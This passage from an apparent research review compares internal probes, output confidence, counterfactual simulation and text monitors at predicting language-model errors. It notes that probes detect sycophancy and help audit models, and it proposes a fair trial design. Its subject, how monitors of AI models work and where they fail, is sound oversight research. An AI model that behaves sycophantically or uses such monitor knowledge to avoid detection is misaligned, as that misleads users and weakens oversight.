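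Output confidence is a strong alternative to probes in other studies. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at detecting wrong answers to 500 trivia questions, computing confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Confidence had the higher AUC in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, by 0.02 to 0.10. (The abstract mentions a gap of 0.157, which the results table does not support.) For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUC was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. The probe's advantage is that it can give a reading before the model starts its answer, although its AUC for Qwen at that point was only 0.630.

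Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made a similar comparison, mainly with Llama 3 8B. They trained each method on ordinary prompts, then tested whether it could still tell right from wrong answers after a change that should not matter, such as typos, new wording or another language. An ordinary probe on the prompt's last token beat the best of four versions of output confidence in only three of ten conditions. Choosing the best version after seeing the results favours confidence, but the probe clearly had no general advantage.

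A more elaborate internal method, counterfactual simulation, did better. In one task, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two limits, so it has to compare the price with each. The researchers first find where the model stores the result of a comparison by copying parts of its activations from one input to another and checking whether the answer changes as expected. For a new input, they copy the stored result into several inputs that the model has already answered correctly. If the model then gives the answer that the result implies, it has probably solved the new input in the usual way, and its answer to that input is likely to be right. The table gives AUCs for seven of the ten conditions.

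| Task and change | Best output confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, other currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Who receives an object, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Facts, different worked examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
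| Following an instruction, longer input | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Following an instruction, new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten conditions. Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can remain reliable when the input changes. Some of the ordinary probe's failures may therefore come from reading the wrong part of an activation. However, counterfactual simulation requires knowing roughly how the model solves the task, which is rarely possible for a concept such as "harmful".

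Comparisons with text-only monitors have also had mixed results. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that a probe detected sycophancy more accurately than a text classifier, by 15.2 percentage points in a reasoning model based on Llama 8B but by at most about five points in two Qwen models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that probes matched or beat text monitors at predicting whether a model's reasoning would lead to a safe reply, but that internal methods did not help an automated model-auditing agent.

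### Access, cost and coverage

Even where the two approaches detect equally much, they suit different testers:

| | Behavioural test | Internal check |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Outputs | Activations |
| Labels needed | None, if the relation between the outputs is clear | Labelled examples to train the probe |
| Cost for each pair | Two full answers | Two readings of the prompt, with no answer needed |
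| What it can detect | Any difference that reaches the answer | Differences in one chosen concept, whether or not they reach the answer |
| Common false alarms | Changes in meaning, answers that differ but are both right | Changes in meaning, errors by the probe |

Cho and colleagues could include GPT-4 in their behavioural tests although its weights are not public. Developers can probe the internals of their own closed models, as Google did with Gemini, but outside auditors would need special access.

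A trained probe takes little compute to run. Kramár and colleagues point out that it can reuse activations the model has already computed, whereas a text monitor has to process the output with a second language model. Counterfactual simulation loses much of this advantage because it reruns the model for every stored input it uses. Preparation also takes effort. The P-StaT experiments by Dies and colleagues took only about 70 hours of GPU time for 21 models, but somebody also had to collect and label thousands of statements for each subject.

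Each probe needs a labelled concept, and this limits what probes can cover more than computing costs do. A harm probe won't detect that a paraphrase has changed a model's arithmetic, but a behavioural test that includes a suitable question may, even if nobody had arithmetic in mind.

### A fair trial

None of these studies directly compares how well internal and behavioural tests predict later failures. Huang and colleagues come closest, but they predict whether the current answer is right, and they compare internal methods with confidence in one answer rather than with consistency across a pair.

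In a fair trial, researchers would apply both tests to the same matched pairs. They would measure how much the answer or its probability changes for the behavioural test, and how much the probe score changes for the internal check. They would then look for failures on inputs that neither test had used, such as new wordings or longer conversations, or on the same questions after somebody has retrained the model for another purpose. They would identify these failures by human judgement or an answer key, without using either test's results.

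For a fair comparison, both tests would need the same false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that a test flags. Otherwise a more sensitive test would seem better just because it flags more items. The LLMorph study's figure of about 38% is a different rate, the share of alarms that were false.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items later fail, and researchers set each test to flag 45 of the 900 sound items, a rate of 5%. The behavioural test catches 50 of the failures. The internal check catches 40, including 15 that the behavioural test missed. Using both would catch 65 failures but could also flag up to 90 sound items. To keep the rate at 5%, the researchers would have to make both tests stricter until together they flag only 45 sound items. If they then catch 58 failures, the internal check has added eight to the 50 that the behavioural test catches alone.

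Eight more failures out of 100 may be chance, so a real trial would need several hundred failures. It would also need to give the behavioural test the same resources as the probe. If the probe uses labelled examples, the behavioural test should be able to use them too, for example to train a classifier on output probabilities. The computing time spent on activations could instead be used to test more paraphrases or more kinds of task, which might catch the same eight failures.

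The trial could also examine the items whose answers did not change. The researchers would compare those whose readings changed with those whose readings stayed the same, after matching them on the model's confidence in its answers. If 10% of the first group later failed and only 4% of the second, the internal check would have found a risk that the consistency test and the model's confidence had both missed. If the two groups failed equally often, the changed readings would not have helped predict those failures.
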